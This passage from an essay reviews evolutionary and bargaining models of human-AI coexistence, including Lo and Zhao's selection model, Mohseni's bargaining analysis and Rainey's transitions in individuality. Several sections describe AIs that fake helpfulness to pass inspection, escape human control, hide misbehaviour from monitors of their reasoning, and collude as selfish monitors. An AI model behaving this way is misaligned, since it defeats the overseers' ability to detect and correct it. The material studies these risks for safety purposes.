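If E can rise without limit, the human population eventually shrinks unless the share of helpful copies is above d/(b + d). When helpful activity does as much good as selfish activity does harm, the required share is 50%. In the worked example, selection favours a helpful share of at most 20%, so people would survive in the long run only if helpful activity did more than four times as much good as selfish activity did harm.

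This result applies to AIs that can keep growing faster than humans without being restored by them, which may not take much self-repair. AIs that multiply by 1.5 in a normal cycle can keep growing through failures in 2% of cycles if they can restore one copy in a hundred themselves. If people can restore every copy they choose, this self-repair lowers the favoured share only from 20% to about 19%. The AIs would keep giving people a little help as the human population shrank to zero.

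If AIs with no self-repair drive down the human population, fewer people are left to restore them, and the next failure destroys more of them. Human numbers can then recover. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population can't dwindle permanently to zero in this case, as long as E has an upper limit. This supports Butler's belief that the machines' need for people would keep humanity alive, although people could suffer repeated collapses. The proof depends on treating the population as a quantity that can shrink to a tiny fraction and grow back, whereas a real population that falls to a few scattered people may not recover.

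When AIs can repair themselves and people's repair capacity grows with their numbers, early luck can decide the outcome. AIs gain more from helping people as the human population grows, and less as it shrinks. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, humans reached the safe side within ten generations in 52% of runs. In one successful run, there were five AI failures during the first human generation, compared with only one in an unsuccessful run, where the AI population grew too quickly for people to catch up.

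Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values for the case with no self-repair and no payment. The favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of them, but a reward equal to 20% of a copy's resources raised this to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao stress that these percentages are not probabilities of human survival, because nobody knows which values are realistic.

The bleak results depend heavily on the assumed form of human growth. Selection explains why AIs might stop helping people, but people die out only because the equation makes unhelpful AIs harmful. People would survive without any help if d were zero, or if exposure levelled off before the harm outweighed g. In reality, the harm would depend on how far the two populations' needs overlapped, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they don't derive the harm from an account of production or resources.

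The equation has no carrying capacity either. When humans and AIs coexist in the main results, both populations grow forever, which is impossible on a finite planet. The model therefore can't easily represent the weaker population settling at a lower but stable level, as it often does in the competition equations. In the model, the human population would also always grow without AI, though several countries' populations are already shrinking for reasons that have little to do with AI.

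### Help that people enforce

For now, developers can retire an AI that misbehaves, so they don't have to rely on the AI's need for repairs. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty on the number of copies that a selfish AI can make. Suppose that helping uses 10% of an AI's resources, pretending to help uses 15%, escaping from human control uses 20%, and inspectors misjudge one AI in ten. Selfish AIs then spread fastest under a 10% penalty, and helpful ones spread fastest under a 30% penalty. But under a 90% penalty, pretenders spread fastest, because a helpful AI risks being penalized by mistake, while in this model a pretender always passes inspection.

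In this example, real help is the best strategy when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If pretending used fewer resources than helping, real help would not be the best strategy at any penalty. This is a serious limitation because looking helpful is often easier than being helpful. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for revealing misbehaviour in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide their misbehaviour and continued it.

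Helpfulness that people have established by force may also fade once people lose control. If people then support all AIs equally, and helping uses 5% of resources, the size of an always-helpful lineage relative to a selfish one falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 training cycles, which Lo and Zhao count as roughly one human generation.

A slower decline could be more deceptive. In simulations where people kept targeting their support after control ended, the share of AIs that were helpful averaged at least 87% over the first generation. In one case, selection was moving that share towards 20%, below the 33% that people needed. Anyone who checked during that generation would have seen mostly helpful AIs and might reasonably have concluded that control was no longer necessary.

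### Bargains between unequal partners

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a *mutualism*. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses bargaining theory to examine how long a mutualism between humans and AI could last. In bargaining theory, each party accepts a deal only if it does at least as well as it would if talks broke down. But a breakdown could leave people worse off than they were before AI existed, so they might accept a deal that also left them worse off than before.

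An AI that doesn't care about people and could produce 90% of its output without them will leave them at most 10% of the world's resources, because their cooperation adds only the other 10% of output. In Mohseni's model, people can still be better off than before if AI has made the resources they keep more than ten times as productive. Those resources have to become more than a hundred times as productive if the AI needs people for only 1% of its output, and no increase is enough if it doesn't need them at all.

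People could also bargain by threatening to cause damage. Mohseni measures the threat relative to everything the AI can produce. Threatening to destroy $1 trillion of output a year is a strong threat if the economy produces $10 trillion a year, but a weak one if it produces $1,000 trillion.

Even if AI badly needs something that people supply, most people may not benefit. When several groups offer the same thing, the AI can make them compete until each accepts very little. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the best chip factories, could do well while everyone else lost out. Other people's welfare would then depend on how that group treated them.

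Mohseni concludes that trade can't substitute for an AI that cares about people, and that such an AI needs protection from less caring competitors. Suppose caring AIs leave 10% of their resources to people and selfish ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate 15% of their resources, selfish AIs lose 7.5% on average and still do better than caring ones. Confiscating 30% would raise the average loss to 15%, and caring AIs would do better. But if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, selfish ones take over once they make up more than a third of it, because too few honest monitors remain.

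Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion by a different method, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both models assume that helping people slows an AI's growth. A commercial system whose customers pay well grows by helping them. The assumption better fits unpaid help, or a future economy in which AIs earn most of their income from one another.

Chakraborty (2026) is more optimistic in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. He proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which institutions keep the relationship fair and let people reverse decisions that turn out badly. His equations describe physical, psychological and social ties between humans and AI. Under certain conditions, the equations have a single state of coexistence, and the system returns to it after a disturbance. In his simulations, too little governance could let one side dominate,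 while too much could hold back development.

Chakraborty therefore agrees with Lo and Zhao that stricter control isn't always better. But his equations include governance as a stabilising force, whereas Lo and Zhao ask whether people would keep up the effort of control and whether AIs would evolve to evade it. His result shows that good institutions could maintain coexistence if they lasted, but gives less reason to expect that they would.

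### Humans as part of a larger individual

Close partners sometimes stop being separate organisms. Genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells to form animals, and two kinds of microbe to form the complex cell. Biologists call such a change a *transition in individuality* because the parts begin to reproduce together, and natural selection then acts on the whole. In a passage reproduced in Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could undergo such a transition and come to function as "an integrated evolutionary individual".

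Humans and AI could evolve to depend on each other without AI entering human DNA. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents to their children's devices. Children would inherit both their parents' genes and an AI shaped by their parents' lives. If some pairings of person and AI left more children than others, selection would act on the pairs, and each partner might gradually become unable to manage without the other.

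Rainey illustrates the principle with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one red and one green, living together in 60 small wells. Every two days, his colleagues picked 30 of the mixtures and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over after 35 rounds. When they picked the mixtures closest to equal parts, which look yellow, both strains survived. Selection among pairs can therefore protect a weaker partner, as long as pairs that lose it don't reproduce.

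The 35 rounds took 70 days, but 35 human generations would take around 900 years. Lo and Zhao estimate that AI might go through 25 to 120 training cycles in each of those generations. Selection among AIs could therefore change the AI partner long before selection among human-AI pairs had much effect. Rainey calls such a transition "imminently realizable". That may be true of the law he imagines, but not of the evolution that would follow.

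Companies could provide a faster route. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey points out that firms compete but don't normally produce offspring that resemble them. If a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI, its owners could copy them into a new firm with new staff. Competition might then favour the combinations of business and AI that spread best, which might be those that recruited people who followed the AI's instructions.

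The microbes that formed the complex cell took on unequal roles. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI, because selection on the combined entity would not depend on which part came first. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible division of labour in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

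A lineage can also produce something that becomes its parasite rather than uniting with it. Rainey's example is a transmissible cancer that began in one Tasmanian devil and now evolves as it spreads from animal to animal.

Hochberg says that a union of humans and AI would not necessarily be threatening, since many earlier transitions took away the parts' autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. But even when the whole is stable, a part may be replaceable. Mohseni gives the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that completely lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their essential work. Absorption protected the mitochondria only while the cell needed them, just as Butler's machines would protect people only while the machines needed repairs.

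If AI absorbed humans as early cells absorbed the bacteria that became mitochondria, whether humans had survived would depend partly on what one counts. Human genes might be as common as ever, and many babies might still be born, much as mitochondria are abundant today. But bacteria have no plans or friendships to lose, so their history can't settle whether absorption would be acceptable to people. Humans could survive as a species and still lose control of their lives, like the "happy slaves" who let an AI decide everything for them.

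*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) separates whether humans and AI form one unit of evolution from whether they form one thinking being. A honeybee colony, for example, reproduces as a unit, although each bee has its own brain. People could similarly belong to a larger evolutionary unit and still think and feel as individuals, which would be a much smaller loss than having their minds merge into something else.

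A practical test of how much independence people had kept would be whether they could stop using AI. Someone who can switch off an AI adviser and still earn a living is using a tool, even if they rarely switch it off. Someone who could not find food, work or a partner without it would be closer to the mitochondrion. Rainey thinks such a change would be hard to recognise because AI would still look like a familiar tool, and each generation might lose only a little of its ability to live without it.
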